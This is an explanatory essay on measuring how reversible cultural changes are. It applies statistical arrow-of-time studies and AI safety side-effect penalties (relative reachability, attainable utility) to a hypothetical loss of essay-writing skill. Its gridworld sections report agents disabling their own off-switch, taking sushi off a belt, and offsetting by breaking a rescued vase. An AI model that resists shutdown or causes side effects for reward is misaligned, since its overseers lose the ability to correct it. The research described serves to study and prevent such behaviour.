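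- 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, described by their democracy, economic inequality and income per person.
- 25 regions in Seshat from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE, described by the size of their societies and their capacity to process information.
- 364 English words in Google Books from 1850 to 2019, half of them associated with emotion and half with rationality, described by how often they appear.

The emotional words gained an average of 0.277 a year in statistical irreversibility between 1900 and 1960, and 0.694 a year between 1990 and 2016. For the rational words, the rate rose from 0.103 to 0.307. Because these values are logarithms, ten years of change in an emotional word would be about 16 times as probable forwards as backwards at the earlier rate, and about 1,000 times as probable at the later rate.

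The average score for countries was positive in most years, and positive over the whole period in all eight world regions. It weakened around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and turned negative at the onset of COVID-19 in 2020, most strongly in the most unequal countries. The negative score means that countries were moving, on average, against the usual direction for their starting points, though not necessarily back to how they had been in an earlier year. The score soon became positive again.

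### Shocks that pass and shocks that last

Bae and colleagues also looked for sudden changes that were very improbable under their model. For each one, they took three consecutive observations, with the sudden change between the first and the second. They then asked whether the middle observation was odd given the other two, and whether the last was odd given the first. The possible combinations of answers give four types of shock.

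| Type | Is the middle observation odd? | Is the last observation odd? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | Not very | Not very | South Korea in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis |
| Recovered | Yes | No | The word "economy" around 1932, during the Great Depression |
| Persistent | No | Yes | China in 2010, when inequality and income both rose |
| Off-path | Yes | Yes | The United States in 2017, when its democracy score fell |

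A recovered shock is the closest of these to a return, but the test covers only two steps, which means two years for a country, about four years for a word and usually two centuries for a region in Seshat. A country that took ten years to recover would not count as recovered, while one that recovered for a year and then relapsed might. Bae and colleagues also set no fixed threshold for a high score, so the boundaries are loose. They call these changes "exogenous", meaning only that the model did not predict them, so the cause could be a war or a flaw in the data or the model.

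### Checking that a direction is more than chance

Even a random sequence will look slightly different backwards, especially if it is short. Ten coin tosses, for example, may well produce more heads early than late. Researchers therefore need to know how much direction would appear by chance, and a study of music offers a simple way to find out.

In *The arrow of time across five centuries of classical music*, González-Espinoza, Martínez-Mekler and Lacasa (2020) analysed 8,856 files of music by 77 composers, from the Renaissance to the early twentieth century. They took one line of notes from each piece and linked two notes whenever every note between them was lower than both. If the notes' links to earlier notes followed the same pattern across the piece as their links to later notes, the piece had no detectable direction.

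González-Espinoza and colleagues then shuffled the notes of each piece 200 times and scored every shuffled version as a null model. They counted a piece as irreversible if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average of its shuffled versions. About 30% of the pieces fell short of this threshold and counted as reversible. The threshold is lenient, because roughly one random sequence in six would pass it if the shuffled scores followed a bell curve. The researchers therefore treat scores up to four standard deviations above the average as weak evidence.

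Despite its title, the study measures direction from one note to the next within a piece, so it cannot show whether composers could go back to writing like Handel. A strong direction within a piece also need not prevent a return to its start. An entr'acte from Tchaikovsky's *Swan Lake* was the third most irreversible piece in the study, but an orchestra can still play it again from the beginning.

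A score near zero also needs checking, because a researcher who finds no direction in a cultural record may have used the wrong test. In *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*, Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025) tried more than 6,000 statistics on data from 35 simulated systems, 20 of them known to be irreversible. For each of those 20, at least one statistic detected the direction, but no single statistic worked for all of them.

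### Why direction is a poor guide to difficulty

Data on past changes rarely record whether anyone tried to reverse them. In the region with the harvest song, 2% of the villages that have stopped singing it take it up again each year. Few villages may try, or many may try and mostly fail, and the data and the score would be the same either way. AI agents face a similar problem when they learn from records of past behaviour which actions are reversible.

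A change can look permanent in a dataset that ends too early. A dataset on Azerbaijan's alphabet that ended in 1990 would include the switch to Cyrillic and fifty years without a switch back, but parliament voted in 1991 to return to Latin letters.

Each society also has only one history. To estimate what else might have happened to a country, Bae and colleagues have to assume that other countries in a similar position are a fair guide. They simulated 1,000 histories of the United States from 1992 to 2022, which ended with widely differing levels of democracy and inequality. Researchers could use such simulations to count how often a country returns to an earlier condition within thirty years. This would estimate the probability of return if people behave much as they have in the past, but not what a government could achieve by spending a billion dollars on trying to restore that condition.

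Change can have a strong direction and later reverse, as it did for the English words in Bae and colleagues' data. Rational words became more common and emotional words rarer until about 1980, when both trends reversed. Statistical irreversibility kept accumulating throughout, and especially fast between 1968 and 1976, close to the turning point. This is possible because the model scores each change relative to the tendencies of its own time, so a word can score positively both while becoming rarer and while becoming more common. Business cycles are another example. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher note that economies tend to expand slowly and contract sharply, which gives the data a clear direction, yet expansions and contractions recur.

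A change can also be statistically reversible but unlikely to be undone. Suppose the number of households weaving creels goes up or down by one each year with equal probability, and has fallen from 60 to 40. This is an unbiased random walk, which González-Espinoza and colleagues' method correctly identifies as reversible. But without outside help, the village has only about a 1-in-200 chance of getting back to 60 households within the next fifty years.

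In Latium, the region around Rome, the average rate of statistical irreversibility is close to zero over more than two thousand years, although a return to an earlier state would be extremely hard. The rate is low because changes that were unusual under the model nearly cancelled out the effect of the ordinary ones. It covers only the size of Latium's societies and their capacity to process information, not the loss of Latin as a language that children learn at home or the end of public sacrifices to Jupiter.

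## Reachability and attainable utility in AI safety research

Statistical irreversibility describes what societies usually do next, which is a poor guide to whether determined people could restore an earlier condition. AI safety researchers have worked on a small, exact version of that problem. They wanted software agents to finish a job without needless damage, so they had to quantify damage. Two of their measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, score an action by how it changes what the agent could still do afterwards. Researchers first tested both in simulated worlds small enough that a reader can check much of the arithmetic by hand.

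### A vase on the shortest path

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Suppose its designer rewards it for crossing a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so the agent walks into it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce the side effects problem.

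The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for breaking lamps, harming the cat, and so on. A ban on all irreversible actions would avoid this endless list but would be too strict. In Krakovna and colleagues' other example, it would prevent an agent from doing its task of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

Their solution is to subtract a general penalty from the reward at every step:

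total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the second or two saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the benefit of making an omelette.

A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, such as "agent by the door, vase intact". An action is anything the agent can do in one time step, including nothing. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The baseline is the state that the actual state is compared with. In a village, a state might be the list of crafts that people still know, an action might be opening a Saturday class, and a policy would be a plan for what to do each year depending on how the previous years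 went.

### Reachability combines time and probability

Reachability is a score from 0 to 1 for how surely and how soon an agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to arrive, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later arrivals count for less. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and γ^N is zero. The maximum is taken over the policies available to the agent, so the score is that of the best policy.

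Suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.97. If a dialect is certain to return in 20 years, its return scores 0.97^20, or 0.54. If it has only a 50% chance of returning, and would still take 20 years, the score is half that, 0.27. A certain return that takes about 43 years also scores 0.27, so the score alone doesn't show whether a return is uncertain or slow.

At this discount factor, halving the probability of a return lowers reachability as much as waiting another 23 years. If γ were 0.99, the equivalent wait would be 69 years, and the even chance of a return in 20 years would match a certain return in 89. One way to choose γ is to treat it as the yearly probability that a return remains possible. Reachability is then the probability of getting back before the opportunity disappears. At 0.97 the opportunity lasts about 33 years on average, which may be reasonable for a craft with a few middle-aged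 practitioners.

If γ is 1, the score is the probability of ever returning, regardless of delay. A return that is certain but takes ten thousand years would score the maximum of 1.

The formula does not include money, so a plan that costs $10 million gets the same score as one that costs $10,000 if they are equally fast and equally likely to work. In the reversibility profile's terms, reachability combines the deadline and the probability into one number and leaves out the budget. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a term for the reward an agent would give up on the way.

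In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, a paper on automated planning, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) include a budget by asking whether an agent can undo an action for at most k units of cost. They calculate this cost for both the cheapest successful route back and the worst case. In their example, a shopping agent can always undo adding an item to its basket for 1 unit. To undo an order that has shipped, the agent has to return the item for 10 units, find it again for 1 and put it back in the basket for 1, so even the cheapest route costs 12. The item may also go out of stock just as the agent tries to add it, and the agent would then have to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit, even if the agent is sure to succeed eventually. Their model has no probabilities, however, so it still doesn't cover everything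 in a reversibility profile.

Reachability measures can also give partial credit for getting close to the target. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues set this credit at e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state reached and the state wanted. An exact return has a distance of zero and earns full credit, while a return at a distance of 0.7 earns about half. Applying this to culture requires deciding how to measure the distance between, say, the creels of 1900 and those of the Saturday class.

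### From one lost state to many

The simplest penalty based on reachability is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

unreachability = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

The unreachability measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases scores the same as breaking one. This is a weakness because an agent that has to break one egg incurs the full penalty and then has no reason to be careful with anything else.

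Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, and not only the baseline. It is the average loss in reachability across all states:

relative reachability = (1 ÷ number of states) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The "max" means that only losses count. A state that has become easier to reach adds zero, so it cannot make up for a loss elsewhere.

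Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the state where both are broken. It has lost access to two of the four states, so the score without discounting is 0.5.

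The score is different if the baseline is a room where only the second vase is broken. Two states can be reached from that room, itself and the one with both vases broken. Two can also be reached from the actual room, where only the first vase is broken. Relative reachability gives a score of 0.25 because one of the states reachable from the baseline cannot be reached from the actual room. Counting the reachable states would miss this difference.

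Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a different worry, that the designer has given the agent the wrong goal and will want to correct it later. The correction would come too late if the agent had already destroyed whatever the right goal required. They propose that the agent preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. For example, damaging an expensive factory machine would interfere with every goal that involves making something on it.

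Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from a given state. The penalty is the average change in it:

attainable utility penalty = (1 ÷ number of goals) × sum over all goals g of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(actual)|

V_g is the most reward the agent could collect from that state if g were its only goal. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues also divide the total change by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so the units used to score the goals don't affect the result.

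The attainable utility penalty is essentially the same as relative reachability if it counts only losses and uses one goal for each state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. The practical difference is that attainable utility lets the designer choose a short list of goals, while relative reachability in its basic form gives every state equal weight.

### Choosing a baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and the obvious candidate is the agent's starting state. This works if only the agent's actions change anything. If other things change too, this baseline gives the agent a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

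An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

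Offsetting isn't always bad. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again. They are more worried about an agent that undoes changes it made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the comparison shows no difference. To catch such effects, researchers simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once with the action and once without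 it, and compare the results.

Doing nothing is also sometimes a bad standard for judging an agent's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Because the crash would spill the coffee, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving.

### Experiments in gridworlds

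A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of three measures and three baselines on the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a third board with a box in the way. On the third board, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner and can never move it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterward. Each agent trained for 10,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs.

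Without a penalty, the agent always pushed the box into the corner. The unreachability penalty didn't change this under any baseline, because both routes make the starting state unreachable and so incur the maximum penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the safer route nearly every time. But with a starting-state baseline, both penalties made the agent take the sushi off the belt, and with an inaction baseline, most versions of these penalties made it put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, both penalties did well on all three boards.

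These results slightly overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that produced the best behaviour by a standard hidden from the agent. A designer who doesn't know in advance which side effects to look for could not tune β this way.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid a different action in each: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. They also varied the design choices one at a time to see which mattered.

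| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same with a starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same with an inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
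| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because of the off-switch problem. An agent that has been shut down cannot achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their off-switch test with an inaction baseline, but they warn that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements.

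The table does not compare the two measures fairly, because relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. The results are stronger evidence about baselines, and about whether gains should count, than about which measure is better.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that random goals worked. Turner and colleagues normally generated 30 at a time, but found that five were enough. If the goals were unrelated, an agent would presumably need a huge number before one of them happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that an action that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others.

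*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests the method in a much larger world based on the Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. This world has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. Using a single automatically generated goal, the standard version of the method earned 98% as much reward as an ordinary agent and caused just over half the side effects. Results varied by task. In the task with the most random change, the agent earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and a cruder penalty for any cell that differed from its starting state did much better.

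### The future-tasks version

Side effects matter largely because someone may want to do something else afterwards. A broken vase is no use to a person who comes in with flowers. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build their penalty on this idea. The agent imagines that after its current task it will get another, drawn at random, which is to reach some particular state. It earns a bonus according to how well it could do that task from where it has left the world:

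bonus = β × average over future tasks of E[γ^N]

N is now the number of steps the future task would take. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would simply reward reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues show why that isn't enough. An agent that breaks an egg while cooking can no longer return to the starting state, so it would lose no more of its bonus by setting the kitchen on fire.

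In this basic form, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so it is worth keeping the sushi away from the customer. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far and is given the same future task. The bonus then depends on whichever of the two would take longer:

bonus = β × average over future tasks of E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N′ is the number of steps the idle agent would need to do a task. The bonus for the task depends on N′ or the number of steps the real agent needs, whichever is larger. If the idle agent needs 5 steps and the real agent needs only 3, the bonus is based on 5. If the real agent needs 8, the bonus is based on 8, so the agent loses part of it. If the idle agent could never do the task because the customer had eaten the sushi, N′ is infinite and the task adds nothing to the bonus, so the real agent gains nothing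 by saving the sushi. In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The idle agent does nothing from the start because Krakovna and colleagues found a flaw in the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Leaving the door open is clearly worse when compared with a world in which the agent never opened it.

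On boards where the agent had to collect coins among movable boxes, a reward for reversibility did not help. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost its whole bonus and then pushed every box (two on the smaller board, three on the larger) into a place from which it could not be moved. An exact calculation of the future-tasks bonus prevented this on the smaller board but ran out of memory on the larger one. A neural network that estimated the bonus worked on both boards, averaging about half a side effect per round on the smaller and one on the larger.

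*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the future-tasks bonus and attainable utility protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones other people care about.

### Learning what is reversible

Outside small worlds, nobody has a complete map of which states lead to which, so agents have to estimate reversibility from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a program that predicts whether a change is more likely than its reverse, which is close to statistical irreversibility. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that this approach fails when an object has fallen out of a robot's reach, because an object lying still looks the same forwards and backwards. Their alternative estimates the discounted probability of returning to an earlier state. It was very good at predicting when an object would slide off a table, but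 the robot often couldn't move its arm in time to stop it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a running estimate of whether an agent can return within a chosen number of steps.

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a network to give higher scores to states that tend to come later. Breaking a hundred vases raised the score about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The scores depend on whose behaviour the network is trained on. If it were trained only on the behaviour of people who practise kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, it might score whole vases higher than broken ones.

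Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to current AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to score a planned action, such as changing a flight booking, from 0 to 1 according to the weakest step in the sequence that would undo it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility by replacing its goals with ratings from any group of overseers, including weaker AI models. The penalty increases after a harmful action and decreases after a safe one, so a designer doesn't have to guess its strength in advance.

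### A toy culture of ten practices

The formulas give unexpected results when applied to practices instead of vases. One example is a hypothetical culture with ten practices, including weaving creels, singing the harvest song and folding dumplings. People can give up any practice at any time, but they can never relearn one they have given up. Losing one practice does not affect the others.

Each practice is either alive or lost, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. While all ten practices are alive, every one of these states is reachable, including the bleak one in which nothing survives. Once weaving is lost, the 512 states that include weaving are out of reach. Each further loss halves the number of reachable states again, so after k losses only a share of 2^(−k) remains. Without discounting, and with the full culture as the baseline:

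relative reachability = 1 − 2^(−k)

For attainable utility, suppose there is one goal for each practice, worth 1 if people can still do it and 0 if they can't. Each loss then reduces one goal out of ten to zero:

attainable utility penalty = k ÷ 10

| Practices lost | Relative reachability | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
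| 9 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

By relative reachability, the first loss accounts for half of the maximum possible damage, and the tenth adds about 0.001. Many people would think the opposite, that the last surviving practice most needs protection. Likewise, breaking one of a hundred independent vases scores 0.5 and breaking all of them scores just under 1, so the measure treats breaking a hundred vases as less than twice as bad as breaking one, even though it was meant to distinguish the two cases.

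This would affect an agent's behavior. Suppose β is 1, the baseline is stepwise and the agent can earn a reward of 0.01 each time it lets a practice die. It would refuse to let the first practice die, because the reachability penalty would be 0.5. But if six had already disappeared for other reasons, the penalty for the seventh would be only 0.008, and the agent would let the remaining four die one by one. With attainable utility, the penalty for each loss would be 0.1, so the agent would protect whichever practices were left.

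Relative reachability counts the options correctly, since each loss halves the number of possible cultures. To count lost practices instead, one can take −log₂ of the share that remains, which is exactly k. Another way is to change the weights, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest doing when people value some states more than others. If only the ten states in which a single practice survives have weight, shared equally, relative reachability also comes to k ÷ 10. The two columns of the table therefore differ because the scores count different things, not because one is about states and the other about goals.

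The score also depends on how an ethnographer divides the culture into practices. Suppose the ethnographer lists creel weaving as two practices, weaving the base and weaving the sides, either of which could survive without the other. There are now eleven practices and 2,048 states. When the village loses the craft, it loses both practices, and the score is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the ethnographer had divided weaving into four practices, the score would be 0.94. The village loses the same craft in each case, and the extra damage comes from states that nobody may care about, such as one where people can make the bottom of a basket but not the sides.

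Attainable utility can avoid this problem, but only if the list of goals stays the same when the description changes. Losing the craft would still score 0.1 with the original ten goals, which include a single one for making creels, but it would score 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18, if each of the eleven practices had its own goal. The score therefore depends on which goals are chosen, but other people can at least see and dispute that choice more easily than a choice of description.

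Both measures sensibly give more weight to a practice on which others depend, without anyone having to say that it is important. If the harvest festival needs a costume that only weavers can make, a village that loses weaving also loses the costume. The possible combinations are then both practices, weaving alone, or neither. Losing weaving puts two of the three out of reach and scores 0.67 on reachability, while losing only the costume scores 0.33. With one goal for each practice, the corresponding attainable utility scores are 0.2 and 0.1.

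Discounting matters when people can relearn what they have lost. Suppose the village could recover weaving with certainty in 20 years. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty for losing it would be zero, because every state would eventually be reachable. With γ at 0.97, the reachability of each of the 512 states that include weaving falls by 0.46, from 1 to 0.54. Averaged over all 1,024 states, the loss is 0.23, a little under half the penalty for a permanent loss. The penalty would be the same whether the recovery cost the village $1,000 or everything it had.

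Counting gains as well as losses has the awkward result of penalizing an agent for saving a practice. Suppose the last weaver in this culture is about to die without having taught anyone, and an agent arranges an apprenticeship that saves the craft. Under an inaction baseline, weaving would have been lost, so the rescue raises the attainable value of the weaving goal from 0 to 1. The attainable utility penalty is 0.1, the same as for destroying a practice that was safe. If relative reachability also counted gains, its penalty for the rescue would be 0.5. An agent that saved weaving but let the harvest song die would have an attainable utility penalty of 0.2, twice that of an agent that only let the song die.

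If only losses count, saving the craft scores zero and letting the song die scores 0.1. This seems a much better way to judge a museum or a ministry of culture, but the gridworld agent disabled its off-switch under the same setting.

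## Whether these measures apply to societies

Relative reachability and attainable utility give exact answers in a gridworld because the designer knows every state, rule and goal. Nobody knows these things about a society. Applying either measure to a cultural change therefore depends on five premises:

1. People can list the states a culture might be in and say how much each one matters.
2. They can estimate how likely the culture is to move from one state to another.
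3. Someone can choose and carry out the best policy for a return.
4. There is a baseline that shows what would have happened without AI.
5. The goals used for scoring stay the same while the culture changes.

The decline of unaided essay writing can serve as a test case for all five measures. In a hypothetical country, 75% of school leavers could once pass a supervised test in which they wrote a three-page argument without AI. Ten years after chatbots reached the schools, only 30% can, and most pupils give a chatbot an outline and edit what comes back. The education ministry's target state is a pass rate of at least 65%. These figures are invented, but a real study would need the same inputs.

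| Input | For unaided essay writing | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| States | Combinations of pupils' skill, teachers' skill and demand from universities | Test results, staff surveys, admission rules |
| Weights | How much it matters that each combination stays within reach | A panel of people who disagree |
| Transition probabilities | The yearly chance that the country loses or regains each feature | Similar past changes, expert forecasts |
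| Policies | What the ministry and the exam board could do together | Their legal powers and budgets |
| Discount factor | How much worse a return in 20 years is than one in 5 | An open choice |
| Baseline | Essay writing in the same country without AI | Regions that adopted AI later |
| Goals | What people want to be able to do with writing | Surveys of several age groups |

Researchers designed both measures as penalties for training software agents, while the ministry would use them to describe a change. Some published criticisms therefore matter less here. For example, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who gradually weakens the penalty may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm, but the ministry has no penalty to set. However, their criticisms of baselines,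 and of measures that do not distinguish good changes from bad ones, apply to societies at least as strongly as to agents.

### Listing the states of a culture

A culture has no natural list of states, so the score depends on which list someone draws up. In the toy culture, the score changed when an ethnographer split weaving into parts. Adding more detail doesn't solve this. Thirty yes-or-no features already produce more than a billion combinations, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate relative reachability exactly for anything much more complex than a gridworld.

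In a detailed description of the world, trivial changes can also outweigh important ones. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to describe the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, but someone still has to choose them. If impact were measured by the amount of matter moved, an action that slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years would count for more than the death of everyone on Earth.

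A workable reply is to use a short list that people with different views can accept. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, which is to calculate reachability for a set of representative states. For essay writing, three features might be enough:

- At least 65% of school leavers pass the supervised test.
- At least 80% of secondary schools have a teacher who can teach and mark unaided essays.
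- At least half of universities require a supervised essay for admission.

The three features give eight possible states, few enough for a panel to discuss and weight one by one. The weights greatly affect the measured loss. Suppose AI has cut the reachability of the state with all three features from 0.9 to 0.4. This drop adds 0.25 to the loss if the panel gives that state half of the total weight, but only 0.05 if the panel gives it a tenth.

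Research on languages provides a precedent. In *Viability and Resilience of Languages in Competition*, Chapel, Castelló and colleagues (2010) describe a society by two numbers, the share of people who speak one of two competing languages and that language's prestige. They count the languages as safely coexisting if each has at least 20% of the speakers. They then calculate from which states a government could restore coexistence by changing the language's prestige, and how long that would take. This is very close to reachability for a cultural trait. But they leave out whether children learn the language from their parents, which Fishman thought mattered most.

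A short list can therefore omit the most important thing, which people may then neglect. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The system would choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. Similarly, a ministry that counted only test passes might be satisfied with pupils who had memorised a template. The premise is much less plausible for a whole culture than for a narrow practice such as essay writing, where it holds well enough if the panel includes people who would notice the template.

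### Estimating the odds of a return

A gridworld agent can push the same box thousands of times to learn what happens, but a country loses essay writing only once, under conditions that no country has met before. Publishing a forecast may also change what schools do.

Past cases can still narrow the range of plausible estimates. Researchers could look at mental arithmetic after pupils got calculators, or handwriting after schools bought computers, and ask how often schools that dropped the skill later restored it. Neither case is a close match, because people using these tools still choose what to calculate or write about. Experts would have to adjust for the differences and state their uncertainty. A hundred schools in one country would also be weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases, because one change in the exam rules could affect them all.

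Suppose the experts conclude that, if the ministry tries, the country has between a 2% and an 8% chance each year of getting back to its target. The chance of a return within twenty years is then between 33% and 81%. If the yearly chance p stays constant, reachability is:

R = γp ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.97, this gives a score between 0.39 and 0.72. The range is wide but still useful. None of the experts think the change is irreversible, and even the optimistic ones see about a one-in-five chance that the country will still be short of its target after twenty years.

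Reporting only the middle estimate of an input can hide the fact that other plausible values lead to the opposite conclusion. Chapel and colleagues use a model with a parameter for how reluctant people are to switch languages. In one version, a government can set a language's prestige at either of two levels. At a moderate value of the parameter, the government can preserve coexistence from any starting share between 20% and 80%, but at a higher value it can do so only from a share between 40% and 60%. A language with 30% of the speakers can therefore be preserved in the first case, but in the second it will fall below the threshold whatever the government does.

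Small accidents also make reversibility hard to measure. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic world, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction, so comparing just two histories makes almost every action's effect look enormous. They take up a suggestion by the researchers Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead. For essay writing, this would mean simulating many futures with AI and many without, then comparing the share of each in which the country meets its target. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version for agents in 2021, but the idea suits societies well because a ministry cares more about the odds than about any one history.

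### Who could carry out the best policy

Reachability is the score of the best available policy, and a gridworld has a single agent to follow that policy. In the hypothetical country, the ministry wants to bring essays back, but universities compete for applicants who would rather not write them, pupils want free evenings, and software companies want to keep selling to schools. No one chooses for all of these groups, so it may be that nobody can carry out the best policy for the country as a whole.

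The formula can allow for this if the maximum covers only the policies a named coalition could carry out, given how everyone else is likely to respond. The score then depends heavily on which coalition is chosen. If everyone cooperated, the country might be certain to reach its target in three years, which scores 0.97³, or 0.91. The ministry and the exam board might have a 60% chance of reaching it in eight years, which scores 0.47. One determined head teacher might have a 5% chance of reaching it in fifteen years, which scores 0.03.

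The middle figure is the most informative, but it depends on guesses about how other people would react. Universities might drop their essay requirement to attract applicants, and a new government might abolish the test. An analyst who leaves out these reactions will overestimate what the coalition can do. It would be sensible to publish scores for several coalitions, including one limited to its current powers and budget.

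Environmental modellers already study systems that people can only partly control. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) model a world with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. They separate what happens by default from what people can achieve with two modest policies, slower growth and a shift to clean energy. They call a set of states a "shelter" if conditions there stay desirable without intervention, and a "trench" if no available policy ever leads back to desirable conditions.

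This classification is more useful to the ministry than a score. Essay writing was in a shelter when pupils had no other way to produce an essay. It would be in a trench if nobody could teach it and no feasible policy could train new teachers. Kittel and colleagues also describe states between these two, where people can keep conditions desirable only through constant effort, or reach a shelter only by passing through a bad period. The ministry could have to choose between paying for extra writing lessons indefinitely and spending the money on retraining teachers while accepting poor results for several years.

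### Measures for more than one person

Even a well-chosen coalition might regain its own options at other people's expense. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shares the objection that relative reachability and attainable utility protect only the acting agent's own options. In one of its examples, several agents share a toolshed, and an agent that carries a tool around for its whole shift loses nothing itself but stops the others from working.

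Their alternative rewards an agent according to how well others could do afterwards. A "caring coefficient", which the designer must choose, sets how much each of the others counts. The designer can also judge an action by the agent it leaves worst off, or ignore improvements so that only harm matters. For essay writing, this would require separate estimates for groups such as pupils at well-staffed schools, pupils at poorly staffed schools and pupils with dyslexia. These estimates would show if one group fell further behind while the national pass rate recovered.

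A person can also lose control over an option that remains available. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) argues that reachability measures miss this because a state may stay reachable only thanks to someone else. Pupils in the hypothetical country can still hand in a good essay, but most of them now depend on a company that could raise its prices or withdraw the product. The ministry's target avoids this problem because it specifies an essay written without AI. A looser target such as "pupils produce good essays" would show no loss.

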